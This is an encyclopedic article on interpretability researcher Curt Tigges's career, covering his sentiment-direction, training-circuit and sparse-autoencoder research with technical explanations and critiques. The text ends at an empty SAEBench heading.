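# Curt Tigges: career and research in neural network interpretability

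## Career and first work in interpretability

Curt Tigges is a researcher in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. He studies language models, the kind of network behind chatbots. His first large paper, *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023), examined how a model keeps track of whether a text is positive or negative. The paper came out of MATS, a mentored research programme in AI alignment, where Neel Nanda was Tigges's mentor. MATS's *Summer 2023* page lists 149 citations for it, compared with 22 and 6 for two other papers that Nanda wrote with scholars from the same cohort.

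Since then, Tigges has studied how a model's mechanisms form during training and worked on tests of sparse autoencoders, which are tools for breaking a network's internal numbers into readable parts. He has also written an essay on AI welfare, *Prioritizing AI Welfare Means Prioritizing Consciousness*. During this period he moved from EleutherAI to Decode Research and then, it seems, to the interpretability company Goodfire.

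### What the field studies

Training a language model adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the network predicts text well. The result is a program that nobody wrote by hand, and nobody knows how it works. The model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how well it would fit next. The numbers it computes between the input and these scores are called activations.

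Almost all current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. Each token position has a running vector, called the residual stream, that every layer reads from and adds to. Attention heads add information they move from one token position to another, so the model can use the beginning of a sentence when it processes the end. Multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs, add the rest and work on one position at a time.

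Researchers often compare how likely a model is to produce two candidate next words by subtracting one word's logit from the other's. If this logit difference, Δ, is the logit of "bad" minus the logit of "good", the model gives "bad" e^Δ times the probability of "good". The two words are equally likely when Δ is 0, and "bad" is about seven times as likely as "good" when Δ is 2.

A logit difference describes a network's behaviour but not its cause. Activation patching is the standard way to look for the cause. The researcher runs the network once and stores its activations, then runs it again on a different input (or runs a different version of the network) and replaces some of the activations with the stored ones. If the output shifts towards that of the first run, the replaced activations carry something that contributes to the difference between the two runs.

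Patching also lets researchers test claims about circuits. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, define a circuit as the smallest subgraph of a model's components that is faithful to the model's behaviour on a task. One of their tasks uses sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where a competent model scores "Mary" above "John". To test a proposed circuit, they run the model on that sentence but overwrite everything outside the circuit with activations from a version in which Mary gives the drink. If the model still scores "Mary" higher, the circuit is sufficient for the task. Circuits often contain less than 5% of the model's connections, so the test disrupts nearly all of the network.

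Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) address a different problem. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it a poor unit of explanation. One suspected reason is that networks hold more concepts than they have neurons by giving each concept its own direction in the space of activations. The broader claim that models represent properties of their input as directions is called the linear representation hypothesis. An SAE is a second network meant to recover these directions. It learns to reconstruct activations as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary. Each item, called a latent, ideally stands for one concept. An influential early paper on using SAEs this way, by Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues, came out of the same MATS cohort as the sentiment paper.

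### Before the first publication

The papers and posts do not cover Tigges's degrees or jobs before 2023. His profile on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and data, links to a personal website and lists "LLM interpretability" as his interest.

The earliest dated source relevant to Tigges's interpretability work is a January 2023 comment on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers post. In the comment, collected in *All of Curt Tigges's Comments + Replies*, he liked the idea of an aid for learning the mathematics of machine learning but thought it treated mathematics as mostly concepts and facts, a mistake he saw in almost every video series and online course on the subject. He estimated that concepts and facts make up "about 5%" of mathematics, or less. He had watched the videos himself and, more than once, remembered the concepts for a while and then forgotten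 them. He said that hard interpretability work takes hundreds of hours of mathematical exercises.

Tigges offered no data for this opinion beyond his own experience and that of people he had watched become fluent. It does show that he already counted himself among people "in ML" some months before his first interpretability post. In an undated comment that also favors practice, he recommended the weekly live sessions in which Bryce Meyer, the main maintainer of the interpretability library TransformerLens, fixes bugs and adds features.

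### A first experiment on a tuned model

In April 2023 Tigges published what appears to be his first interpretability work, on the blog of EleutherAI, a non-profit research group known for its open language models. The post, more a tutorial than a study, was meant to show that an ordinary researcher could now train a model by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method used to train ChatGPT and Claude, and then examine what the training had changed inside it. Tigges thought such training may give rise to behaviour, such as planning or deception, that is worth understanding before people hand over more tasks to models. He used two free libraries, TRLX for the training and TransformerLens, which Nanda created, for the analysis.

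In the usual form of RLHF, people rate a model's outputs and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict the ratings. An algorithm then adjusts the first model so that its outputs receive higher rewards. Tigges skipped the human raters and used a sentiment classifier as the reward model. He started with a copy of GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model from 2019, that already wrote both positive and negative film reviews, and rewarded it for negative ones. The reward was the probability that the classifier gave to the label "negative". Tigges describes the classifier as another version of GPT-2, but his code loads DistilBERT, a small model from a different family. Prompts came from the first four words of real reviews. The training changed only the last two layers, and a penalty kept the model's predictions close to those of the original. Tigges noted that without the penalty, models often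 end up producing gibberish that gets a high reward.

He then gave both models the prompt "This movie was really". The original continued with "good" and the tuned model with "bad". The logit difference between "bad" and "good" was −0.09 in the original and 2.02 in the tuned model, so "bad" went from slightly less likely than "good" to about seven and a half times as likely.

Tigges then looked for where in the network the change had occurred. He first used the logit lens, which shows what the model would predict if it stopped at a given layer. The two models gave identical readings until layer 10, the second-to-last layer (counting from 0), because training had left everything before it unchanged. The readings differed slightly in the middle of layer 10 and widely in layer 11. He then broke the score down by component and found that layer 10's MLP had by far the largest influence on it.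 Among that layer's attention heads, heads 4 and 9 differed most between the models.

None of this established a cause, because heads in layer 11 might only be reacting to what layer 10 had written into the residual stream. So Tigges patched activations from the tuned model into the original. When he patched one head at a time, heads in layer 11 changed the logit difference most, with head 10 having the largest effect, but the two heads in layer 10 also had a clear effect. He then patched both layer-10 heads together, and the original model now scored "bad" above "good".

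Judging by the numbers alone, the flip seems to be weaker evidence than it first appears, because the original model was close to a tie.

It favoured "good" by only 0.09, while the gap between the two models was about 2.1, so a patch that closed just over 4% of the gap would have reversed the order. Tigges wrote that the patch had not fully recovered the tuned model's behaviour.

He also found that patching the residual stream entering layer 11 had an effect only at the fourth token position, which he called overwhelmingly important. But an effect there would be expected anyway, because the fourth position is the last word of the prompt, where the model predicts the next word.

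A larger limitation, which Tigges acknowledged, is that these findings come from one four-word prompt and one pair of adjectives. His proposed next steps were to test prompts of other lengths and structures, to study longer generated text using the reward model to score its tone, and to determine what the two heads do, which the experiment leaves open.

The post's summary contains two errors. It lists the important heads as L10H4 and L11H9, but the experiment used L10H4 and L10H9 (layer 10, heads 4 and 9). It also gives the prompt's fourth word as "very" instead of "really".

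A reader on LessWrong asked whether the tuned lens, a refinement of the logit lens, would have changed the results. Tigges agreed that the tuned lens was generally better but doubted it would matter here, because the logit lens was only a small part of the analysis. That seems right, since the evidence for the two heads comes from the patching.

### MATS and Nanda's mentorship

Two months after the post, Tigges entered MATS, then called SERI MATS. The programme's entry for the paper by Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues lists him and Oskar John Hollinsworth as its fellows. According to the *MATS Summer 2023 Postmortem*, 461 people applied and 69 entered the remote training phase, which ran from 5 to 30 June 2023. Sixty continued to the research phase, which had 15 mentors and ran from 10 July to 1 September. Most of the sixty worked in an office in Berkeley. The sentiment paper acknowledges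 two months of funding, lodging and office space in Berkeley from the programme, which fits these dates.

Nanda ran his own version of the training month. A scholar in his 2023 stream recalls, on a page titled *SERI MATS*, a month of reading and learning about the research to come. *Apply for MATS Winter 2023-24*, the call for the following cohort, describes two weeks of learning mechanistic interpretability, then a two-week research sprint in pairs. It refers applicants to the overview from the previous round, so Tigges's training month was probably similar.

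The research phase is better documented, because Tigges and colleagues recorded who did what. Nanda suggested the initial project brief, provided "considerable mentorship" during the research and analyzed individual neurons for the appendix. Atticus Geiger of Stanford, who had more background in causal analysis, was a second mentor and proposed testing the results on a standard collection of film reviews. Hollinsworth worked on finding the direction that represents sentiment and showing that it had a causal effect. Tigges did the circuit analysis and in the process discovered that models also store sentiment at neutral tokens such as commas.

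So the topic came from the mentor, and one of the two main findings came from Tigges. This kind of arrangement was common at MATS. The *MATS Summer 2023 Postmortem* reports a survey in which about a quarter of scholars had total control over their research direction, another quarter picked from a list or received a project, and the rest fell in between. Mentors often had only an hour or two a week for technical discussion.

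The project also shared much with Tigges's work in April. It used GPT-2 small again, along with larger models, and the researchers again had the model complete a verdict on a film while they measured a logit difference and patched activations. The scale of the testing changed, and the patched activations now came from the same model reading a review of the opposite tone.

### EleutherAI and Stella Biderman

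The sentiment paper, published in October 2023, lists Hollinsworth's affiliation as SERI MATS and Tigges's as EleutherAI. The circuits paper of July 2024 still lists Tigges at EleutherAI, with an eleuther.ai address, and includes his colleague Stella Biderman as a co-author. Biderman is the first author of the paper that introduced Pythia, a suite of open language models of many sizes. Tigges and colleagues chose Pythia for the circuits work because each model comes with 154 saved checkpoints, from before the first training step to the last, and few other suites let researchers observe how a mechanism develops during training.

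Dylan Zhang, Tigges, Biderman and colleagues also studied whether transformers can learn structural recursion, in which a program handles a nested object by handling each of its parts in turn, such as the branches of a tree. They trained transformers to imitate such programs from examples and found that the models tended to learn shortcuts that fail on cases rare in the training data.

### Decode Research and Joseph Bloom

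By November 2024 Tigges had moved to Decode Research, one of the backers of Neuronpedia. This public website, created by the former Apple engineer Johnny Lin, lets anyone look up an SAE latent, see which texts activate it most and test it on new texts. At Decode, Tigges turned to work on SAEs, with Joseph Bloom as a regular co-author. According to MATS, Nanda also mentored Bloom, in the programme's fifth cohort, the one after Tigges's, and Bloom had maintained TransformerLens. Bloom now heads model transparency at the UK government's AI Security Institute.

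The SAE work led to *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, on whether SAE latents are basic units, and to *SAEBench*, a set of tests for comparing SAEs. The table merges workshop and conference versions of the same work. Venues and co-authors come from ML Anthology's *Tigges, Curt* page, which gives no affiliations. The affiliation for the recursion paper is inferred from the EleutherAI papers on either side of it.

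| Paper | Date | Tigges's affiliation | Venue | Main collaborators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, later *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* | October 2023 | EleutherAI | ICML 2024 workshop | Nanda, Hollinsworth, Geiger |
| *Transformer-Based Models Are Not Yet Perfect at Learning to Emulate Structural Recursion* | January 2024 | Probably EleutherAI | TMLR 2024 | Biderman, Zhang |
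| *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* | July 2024 | EleutherAI | NeurIPS 2024, after an ICML workshop | Biderman, Hanna |
| *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, with the related *Stitching Sparse Autoencoders of Different Sizes* | 2024–2025 | Decode Research | ICLR 2025, after a NeurIPS workshop | Nanda, Bloom, Leask |
| *SAEBench* | 2025 | Decode Research | ICML 2025 | Nanda, Bloom, Karvonen |

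Every paper in the table has either Nanda or Biderman as a co-author, but not both. Tigges is first or joint first author of the sentiment and circuits papers. He is fifth of eight authors on one SAE paper and fourth of fifteen on the other, so it is harder to say which ideas in them are his.

### Circuit tracing and the move to Goodfire

Tigges returned to circuits in 2025 with a newer tool, the cross-layer transcoder. It resembles an SAE, but it learns to reproduce what a model's MLPs compute across several layers instead of reconstructing the activations at one place. Researchers can use its latents as the nodes of an attribution graph, which shows which latents contributed to a given output and through which others. The PyPI entry for *decode clt* describes a software package for these transcoders, which users install from Tigges's code repository. The package's name suggests a link to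 Decode, and its instructions mention attribution graphs, which Anthropic introduced in March 2025, so he was probably still working with Decode that spring.

In *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, Lin (2025) announced on 6 August 2025 a joint report from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues replicate and extend earlier work on attribution graphs in the report, which names eighteen people and lists Tigges as one of eleven core contributors.

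There is little evidence for Tigges's latest move, to Goodfire. An aggregator page stored in April 2026 lists Tigges as a researcher there, but Goodfire's own company page does not name any employees. Goodfire describes itself as a research company that uses interpretability to understand, learn from and design AI systems, and its goal is AI that people can debug and shape like software. The joint report does not show when Tigges moved, because Goodfire and Decode both took part and the contributor list does not give employers. If the listing is right, Tigges most likely changed jobs between spring 2025 and April 2026.

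## Experiments on sentiment and on circuits during training

### A direction for sentiment

In *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* (2024), the published version of their 2023 paper, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues asked whether a model represents sentiment along a single direction in its residual stream. If it does, how far an activation points along that direction should show how positive the text is, and changing that value should change what the model predicts.

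Tigges and his colleagues generated short film reviews from a template, such as "I thought this movie was horrible, I hated it. Conclusion: This movie is". The adjective and the verb were either both positive or both negative. Completing the template was the simplest task they could think of that even their smallest models could do without extra training. They had 85 adjectives and kept 30 for testing.

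The paper finds the direction in three ways, each using the residual stream activations at the adjective. K-means sorts the activations into two clusters without labels, and the direction runs from the centre of one to the centre of the other. Logistic regression trains a classifier on labelled reviews and takes its weights as the direction. Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for the direction that most affects the model's prediction when researchers swap the activations' components along it between a positive and a negative review.

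That swap is called directional patching. Ordinary activation patching replaces a whole vector, while directional patching replaces only the part that lies along one direction. Let x be the activation in the run under test, y the activation at the same place in a review of the opposite tone, and d a direction of length 1. The patch replaces x with

x′ = x − (x · d) d + (y · d) d

The second term removes x's component along d, and the third adds y's. The rest of x, which is orthogonal to d, is unchanged. DAS adjusts d by gradient descent so that this patch moves the logit difference as far as possible towards the other review's verdict.

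The harder test used the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of sentences from real film reviews with human sentiment labels. Tigges and colleagues took phrases that Pythia-1.4b already classified correctly and matched them by length into 460 pairs. They applied the directions learned from the template without retraining. The table gives the results for the best layer.

| Method | Template verdicts flipped | Treebank verdicts flipped | Average shift, template | Average shift, Treebank |
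|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 100% | 53.5% | 109.8% | 47.0% |
| Logistic regression | 86.4% | 16.8% | 71.1% | 30.8% |
| K-means | 72.7% | 14.8% | 67.2% | 22.1% |
| Random direction | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

A shift of 100% means that the logit difference changed sign and kept its size, so a shift of 50% means that the two verdicts are tied. The DAS direction shifted Treebank phrases by 47% on average, which is consistent with about half of them flipping. In a single layer, the direction therefore accounts for a little under half of the difference between positive and negative phrases in real text. That is a large share for a direction learned from a few dozen adjectives, and the random direction had almost no effect.

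DAS has an advantage in this comparison, because its training maximises the same quantity that the test measures. The other two methods flipped only about a sixth of the Treebank verdicts. Tigges and colleagues regard all the directions as noisy approximations of the same one. The first version of the paper reported a cosine similarity of 0.87 between the DAS and logistic regression directions in GPT-2 small (1 would mean identical). But the noise matters a good deal if DAS can flip three times as many verdicts as the other methods.

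DAS did no better when it could swap more than one dimension. It flipped 49.0% of Treebank classifications with two dimensions and 39.4% with three. This looks like evidence for a single direction, though the extra dimensions could also have fitted quirks of the template. The test would not detect a second dimension of sentiment that the template never uses.

Other checks suggest that the direction tracks meaning and not just a list of words. A k-means direction trained on 60 English adjectives also picked out positive and negative phrases in the French translation of *Harry Potter*. In "Don't doubt it", GPT-2 small's early layers place "doubt" on the negative side and its later layers place it on the positive side. The sign flipped in at least 96% of 27 such examples with each of the three methods for finding the direction.

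### Sentiment stored at commas

Tigges and colleagues found that GPT-2 small judges the sentiment of a movie review in two ways. Attention heads at the last word of the prompt attend directly to words in the review such as "horrible" and "hated". The model also uses an indirect method. In the nine-head circuit they identified, some heads first write the sentiment onto the last "movie" in the prompt, a neutral word, and others read it from there. The researchers call this indirect pattern the summarization motif.

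Tigges and his coauthors tested how much sentiment information Pythia-2.8b carries at punctuation. They used stories about two characters, one who loves parties and one who hates them, which end with a phrase like "Jack feels very". They patched in activations from a story with the preferences reversed, and froze the attention patterns so that attention could not shift to other tokens. Patching the phrases before the punctuation lowered the logit difference by 38%. Patching only the commas and full stops lowered it by 37%, so the punctuation mattered about as much as the words that expressed the preference. Patching everything lowered it by 75%.

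The effect also grew with distance. In a version with full stops after the preferences, patching the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of patching the phrases. Adding 22 tokens of irrelevant text after each preference raised the ratio to 1.15.

To test this on real text, they returned to the Treebank and chose sentences that had at least one comma and that Pythia-2.8b classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. They removed the sentiment direction by replacing each activation's component along it with an average value. Removing it at every token in every layer cut accuracy to 62%, where guessing would give 50%. Removing it only at commas cut accuracy to 82%. Replacing the whole residual stream at commas cut accuracy to 81%, so nearly all of the commas' contribution to the classification lay along this one direction.

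Tigges and colleagues conclude that nearly half of the direction's effect passes through commas, because removing the direction at commas lowered accuracy by 18 points, 47% of the 38-point drop from removing it everywhere. The logit difference gives a smaller share, about a quarter. It fell by 18% when they removed the direction at commas and by 71% when they removed it everywhere. Accuracy changes only when the model's verdict on a sentence flips, so a quarter is probably the better estimate of how much sentiment the commas hold.

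According to the paper's abstract, a single direction "mostly captures" sentiment. The removal experiment supports this, since removing that direction eliminated 38 of the 50 percentage points of accuracy above chance, while removing random directions changed accuracy by less than 1%. On longer reviews from the Internet Movie Database, removal reduced accuracy from 100% to 57%. But some sentiment remained in both cases, and the single-layer swap moved Treebank phrases less than halfway. "Mostly" seems fair for classifying film reviews as positive or negative, but is harder to defend for everything a model represents about sentiment.

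### Straight and curved representations

In October 2026, Du, Shi and colleagues tested the broader claim directly in *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*. They had GPT-4o write positive and negative versions of 221 events, each in eight styles, such as formal, casual or suitable for children. Using versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma, they then subtracted the activations for each negative text from those for its positive counterpart.

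When averaged over events, these differences pointed in almost the same direction across styles, with cosine similarities of 0.95 to 0.98. But this shared direction accounted for only 17–30% of the squared length of a typical pair's difference.

This is less damaging to the sentiment paper than it sounds. Two texts about the same event differ in many words, and all those differences end up in the remainder. Du and colleagues showed that part of the remainder reflects tone and audience. When they pushed Llama towards another tone, along a direction at right angles to the sentiment direction, the output kept the requested sentiment in 150 of 152 cases. So the remainder seems to hold a lot of information about how a model expresses a sentiment, and the shared direction still does much to determine which sentiment it expresses.

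*Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, a November 2026 paper, supports the same conclusion. A direction trained on sentiment labels moved a small Qwen model's verdicts further than directions derived from emotions did, and at least five times as far as the strongest of 50 random directions.

Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) raise a different challenge in *The Shape of Beliefs*, arguing that straight directions are often the wrong description of a model's activations. Atticus Geiger co-authored both this paper and the sentiment paper. The researchers gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of numbers drawn from a bell curve. After about a hundred numbers, the model's predictions for the next one matched the bell curve's average and spread. As the researchers varied the average from 300 to 700, the activations traced a curved path.

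The curve matters for steering the model. Moving activations in a straight line from "average 300" towards "average 700" brought the predicted average to 500, but it also spread the predictions much more widely than they should have been. Moving activations along the curve changed the average and left the spread nearly unchanged.

The sentiment experiments could not have detected a curve like this because they compared positive text with negative text, and a straight line always connects two clusters. Even the Treebank test collapsed the human ratings into two classes. The success of logistic regression does not rule out a curve either, since Sarfati and colleagues could read the average off their curved representation with linear classifiers at every layer.

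The first version of the sentiment paper comes closest to testing the middle range. Tigges and colleagues added larger and larger negative multiples of the direction while a model continued a positive review, and the continuations became steadily more negative without becoming incoherent. They were wary of the result because the method can push activations outside their normal range. A better test would use text graded from awful to superb and check whether the activations in between lie on the line. *The Shape of Beliefs* acknowledges that its evidence for curvature comes only from numbers, and whether sentiment curves too is an open question.

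### Circuits across Pythia's training

The sentiment experiments used models that had finished training. Deployed models often receive further training, and a circuit found in one snapshot might not remain afterward. In the 2024 circuits paper, Tigges, Michael Hanna, Qinan Yu and Stella Biderman studied the circuits for four tasks throughout the training of the Pythia models.

Pythia's models have between 70 million and 12 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and were all trained on the same data. Each model has 154 checkpoints, with 11 covering the first 512 training steps and the rest coming every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000. Each step processes 2.1 million tokens, for a total of about 300 billion. To save computing time, the researchers looked for circuits only in models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. For the two larger models, they measured only behaviour.

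The tasks were all ones that small models can learn:

- **Indirect object:** finish the earlier sentence about John and Mary, in which John gives the drink, with "Mary".
- **Gendered pronoun:** finish "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" with "he".
- **Greater-than:** finish "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32.
- **Subject-verb agreement:** follow "The keys on the cabinet" with "are".

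Patching every connection separately at every checkpoint would have taken too long, so Tigges and his coauthors used a faster method, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients. It estimates from a few passes through the model how much corrupting each connection would reduce performance. They then kept the highest-scoring connections and searched for the smallest set that preserved at least 80% of the full model's performance.

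In Pythia-160m, the circuit for the John and Mary sentence works in three steps. Induction heads, which detect earlier occurrences of the current token, signal that John has already appeared. S-inhibition heads (the S stands for the subject, John) use this signal to steer the name-mover heads away from John. The name-mover heads then attend to Mary and copy her name to the output, while copy suppression heads lower the score of John, the name that occurs most often. The larger models also use duplicate-token heads in the first step.

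The circuit components appeared at similar points in training in models of very different sizes. Most models had induction heads soon after 2 billion tokens, and the greater-than ability followed immediately. Name-mover heads emerged between 2 and 8 billion tokens, during or just before the point where the model began to give "Mary" the higher probability. All of this happened within the first 3% of training. Past a certain size, bigger models did not learn faster. On the indirect-object task, the two largest models learned more like Pythia-160m than like the mid-sized models.

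Tigges and colleagues suggest that a model can learn the task only as fast as these heads form. They also connect the shared timing to a theory that models learn skills in order of how often they are needed in the training data. Both ideas fit the results, but the study tested neither directly, since every model saw the same data.

Individual attention heads sometimes lost their functions during training. In Pythia-160m, head 6 of layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion. The main successor head, which helps with the greater-than task by raising the score of the next item in a sequence, weakened late in training while another head took over its function. The model maintained its performance in both cases.

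To see whether the algorithm had also changed, the researchers measured how much of each step's effect ran through the expected kinds of head. The shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step, and did not jump when heads changed roles. The same three steps described the algorithm in models with up to 2.8 billion parameters.

This is good evidence that the roles persist, but weaker evidence that the whole algorithm does, because at each checkpoint the researchers first selected the heads that passed a test for the role. Whatever produces the rest of the effect could change without affecting the scores.

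Larger models also had larger circuits. The correlation between model size and the average number of components was 0.9 for greater-than, 0.72 for the indirect-object and agreement tasks, and 0.6 for pronouns. Pythia has only six sizes in the range studied, and with six data points a correlation needs to be above about 0.81 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so only the greater-than result is significant.

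### Later tests on other models

The paper's main stated limitations are that its tasks are simple, that harder tasks might allow more varied solutions, and that all its models come from one family. Several later papers offer mixed evidence on these limitations.

The finding that a function persists while the heads performing it change has held up best. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) tracked induction heads in three models with about a billion active parameters: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B, which was trained on different data, and OLMoE, which sends each token through only part of the network. Induction appeared by about 6, 10 and 20 billion tokens respectively (OLMoE has no earlier public checkpoint). The heads that first performed induction made up only part of the final circuit. Of all the heads in either the early set or the final circuit, about a third were in both.

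Xu also checked whether the replaced heads still mattered. In Pythia 1B, disabling the heads that later dropped out lowered accuracy by 10 percentage points when the circuit first formed but did not lower it at the end of training. In OLMoE, some heads that had lost the induction pattern still mattered because they had switched to performing an earlier step of the same mechanism.

The random seed used in training seems to have little effect on when attention heads take on their functions, at least in very small models. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) reports that heads attending to the previous token emerged at roughly the same checkpoints for every random seed of Pythia-14M.

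Model size can matter more than the circuits paper found. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) examines a harder task, in which a model must learn from examples in the prompt which label to give. One part of the circuit keeps the model from giving a label when none of the labels in the prompt has been repeated. This part appeared between 315 and 839 billion tokens in the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2, but was largely in place by 42 billion tokens in the 7-billion-parameter version. The smaller model never learned the full task. Tigges and his co-authors had expected this kind of exception on harder tasks.

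The claim that different models use the same algorithm has held up less well. In a companion paper, *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (June 2026), Xu ran the indirect-object task on the same three models and disabled one type of head at a time. The largest drop in accuracy came from disabling the S-inhibition heads in OLMo 1B (32 percentage points) and the name movers in OLMoE (18 points). In Pythia 1B, disabling heads that attend to the previous token lowered accuracy by 82 points, while disabling the name movers raised it by 7.

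The Pythia result probably conflicts less than it seems to with the circuits paper, which found name movers central throughout that family. Previous-token heads usually feed induction heads, so disabling them would break the first step of the three-step circuit. The 7-point gain is also not far outside what disabling random heads in the same layers produced. When Xu disabled the name movers and S-inhibition heads together, accuracy fell by 53 points and the model ranked the wrong name above the right one. That suggests the late heads do matter in Pythia 1B and that the model can partly compensate for losing one group. The differences between the three families are harder to discount.

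Li and Subramani (2026) raise a more basic problem in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*. They extracted circuits for six tasks in five models, using the same attribution method as the circuits paper but scoring whole components instead of connections. Disabling a task's own circuit lowered performance on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more, on average, than disabling another task's circuit. The circuits for different tasks consisted largely of the same MLPs.

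If this also holds for Pythia, it would affect some of the 2024 results much more than others. The work on name movers and the three-step algorithm tested what particular heads do, so it does not depend on the circuit being specific to the task. The comparisons of circuit size and membership do depend on that, and they are nearly all the paper's evidence on how the models perform the pronoun and agreement tasks. Those tasks rely mainly on MLPs, and their circuits may be partly made up of components that the models use for almost anything.

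## Testing sparse autoencoders

The circuits in Tigges's 2024 paper are built from coarse units: attention heads and whole MLP layers. One MLP layer in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons, so knowing that a circuit uses the layer gives little information about what the layer computes there. Sparse autoencoders are meant to provide finer units. At Decode Research, Tigges worked on two papers about how good these units are. In November 2026 he was first author of a third paper, which argues for using single neurons instead.

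### How an SAE works

An SAE has two parts, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes an activation vector x and computes a strength for every latent in the dictionary:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so most latents stay off for any given input. Each latent also has a direction, stored as a column of W_dec. The decoder multiplies each direction by its latent's strength and adds up the results:

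x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Training adjusts the W matrices and the b vectors to lower the loss

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second term penalizes every active latent, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Researchers call the average number of active latents L0.

As an invented example, suppose a model represents "blue" as the direction (1, 0) and "square" as (0, 1), and the activation for a blue square is (3, 4). An SAE with latents for "blue" and "square" can activate them at strengths 3 and 4 and rebuild the vector exactly. With λ = 0.1, its loss is 0 + 0.1 × 7 = 0.7. An SAE that has only the "blue" latent rebuilds (3, 0), and its loss is 16 + 0.3 = 16.3.

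### The hope for natural units

Interpretability researchers first hoped that individual neurons would be the basic units of a model's computation. When neurons proved hard to interpret, SAE latents looked like a better candidate. Anthropic announced early results with learned features in 2023 and reported that the features were largely universal between models, as one would expect if they belong to the computation and are not just a product of the SAE's training. Some researchers conjectured that a large enough dictionary would recover a model's "true features". In the same announcement, Anthropic described dictionary size as a "knob" for seeing the model at coarser or finer resolution, which fits poorly with the idea of one correct list of features.

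In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) defined a canonical set of units as one that would be unique, complete and atomic (no unit splits into smaller ones). They tested completeness by stitching SAEs together and atomicity by training SAEs on other SAEs.

Bussmann and Leask introduced stitching in a July 2024 post, *Stitching SAEs of Different Sizes*, written in Nanda's stream at MATS. Tigges co-authored the workshop version, *Stitching Sparse Autoencoders of Different Sizes* (2024). Because an SAE's output is a sum, a researcher can add one latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one and measure the change in error. If the error falls, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked, and Leask and colleagues call it a novel latent. If the error rises, the latent duplicates information already in the smaller SAE. They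 call this a reconstruction latent and swap it in for its counterparts in the smaller SAE.

Trying every combination would take too long, so the researchers classified latents by similarity. In GPT-2 small, a latent counted as novel if its direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every direction in the smaller SAE. By this rule, 657 latents in a 1,536-latent SAE were novel compared with a 768-latent one. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller SAE have a similarity of only about 0.3.

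Adding all the novel latents cut the smaller SAE's squared error by almost 10%. The difference in error between the two SAEs is about 18%, so novel latents explain only around half of the larger one's advantage. The other half must come from the swaps, which suggests that reconstruction latents do more than repeat what the smaller SAE already had. Still, the novel latents alone show that the smaller dictionary is incomplete.

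### Taking latents apart

Some latents in the larger SAEs each resembled several latents in the smaller one. This might happen because a latent for a combination of features can lower the loss. If the SAE in the invented example had a "blue square" latent with direction (0.6, 0.8), activating that latent alone at strength 5 would rebuild (3, 4) exactly. The loss would fall from 0.7 to 0.5, even though the SAE would have learned nothing new about colours or shapes. With three colours and three shapes, a large SAE might learn nine combinations when six latents, one for each colour and shape, would be enough.

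To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained an SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the latent directions of another SAE. They used it to describe each of the 49,152 latents in a GPT-2 SAE as a combination of about four meta-latents from a dictionary of 2,304. A latent for Albert Einstein decomposed into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E.

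GPT-4o-mini then read descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and had to pick the original latent out of five. It was right 73% of the time on a sample of 1,000, against 20% for guessing. The test was fairly easy because the four wrong answers were random latents, so a rough match of topic would often be enough. The meta-SAE also explained only 55% of the variance in the latents' directions. The "Einstein" latent may well combine "scientist", "German" and "famous" with something specific to Einstein, which would make it partly a unit of its own.

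The stronger evidence for composition is that the meta-latents closely resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. When the researchers replaced each meta-latent's direction with its nearest match from that SAE and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE did only slightly worse.

Neither method tests uniqueness directly, but researchers at EleutherAI did by training SAEs that differed only in their random seed. The SAEs shared about 53% of their features, and the overlap shrank as the SAEs grew. Leask and colleagues found that 94% of latents had a close match between GPT-2 SAEs of equal size. The two results may be compatible if the GPT-2 SAEs were small, but a canonical set of features should not depend on the seed at any size.

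The practical way to choose a dictionary size is to try several on the task at hand. A bigger dictionary will probably capture some information that a smaller one missed, but also merge some concepts that the smaller one kept apart. When Leask and colleagues used single latents to detect known concepts, the best size varied by dataset.

The paper's experiments covered two language models and no very large SAEs. The paper leaves open the possibility that SAEs are useful, that canonical units exist, and that a different training method could avoid the problem. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda proposed such a method in December 2024, the Matryoshka SAE. It nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones and trains each to reconstruct the activation by itself, so the general latents cannot depend on the specific ones for part of the reconstruction.

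### SAEBench

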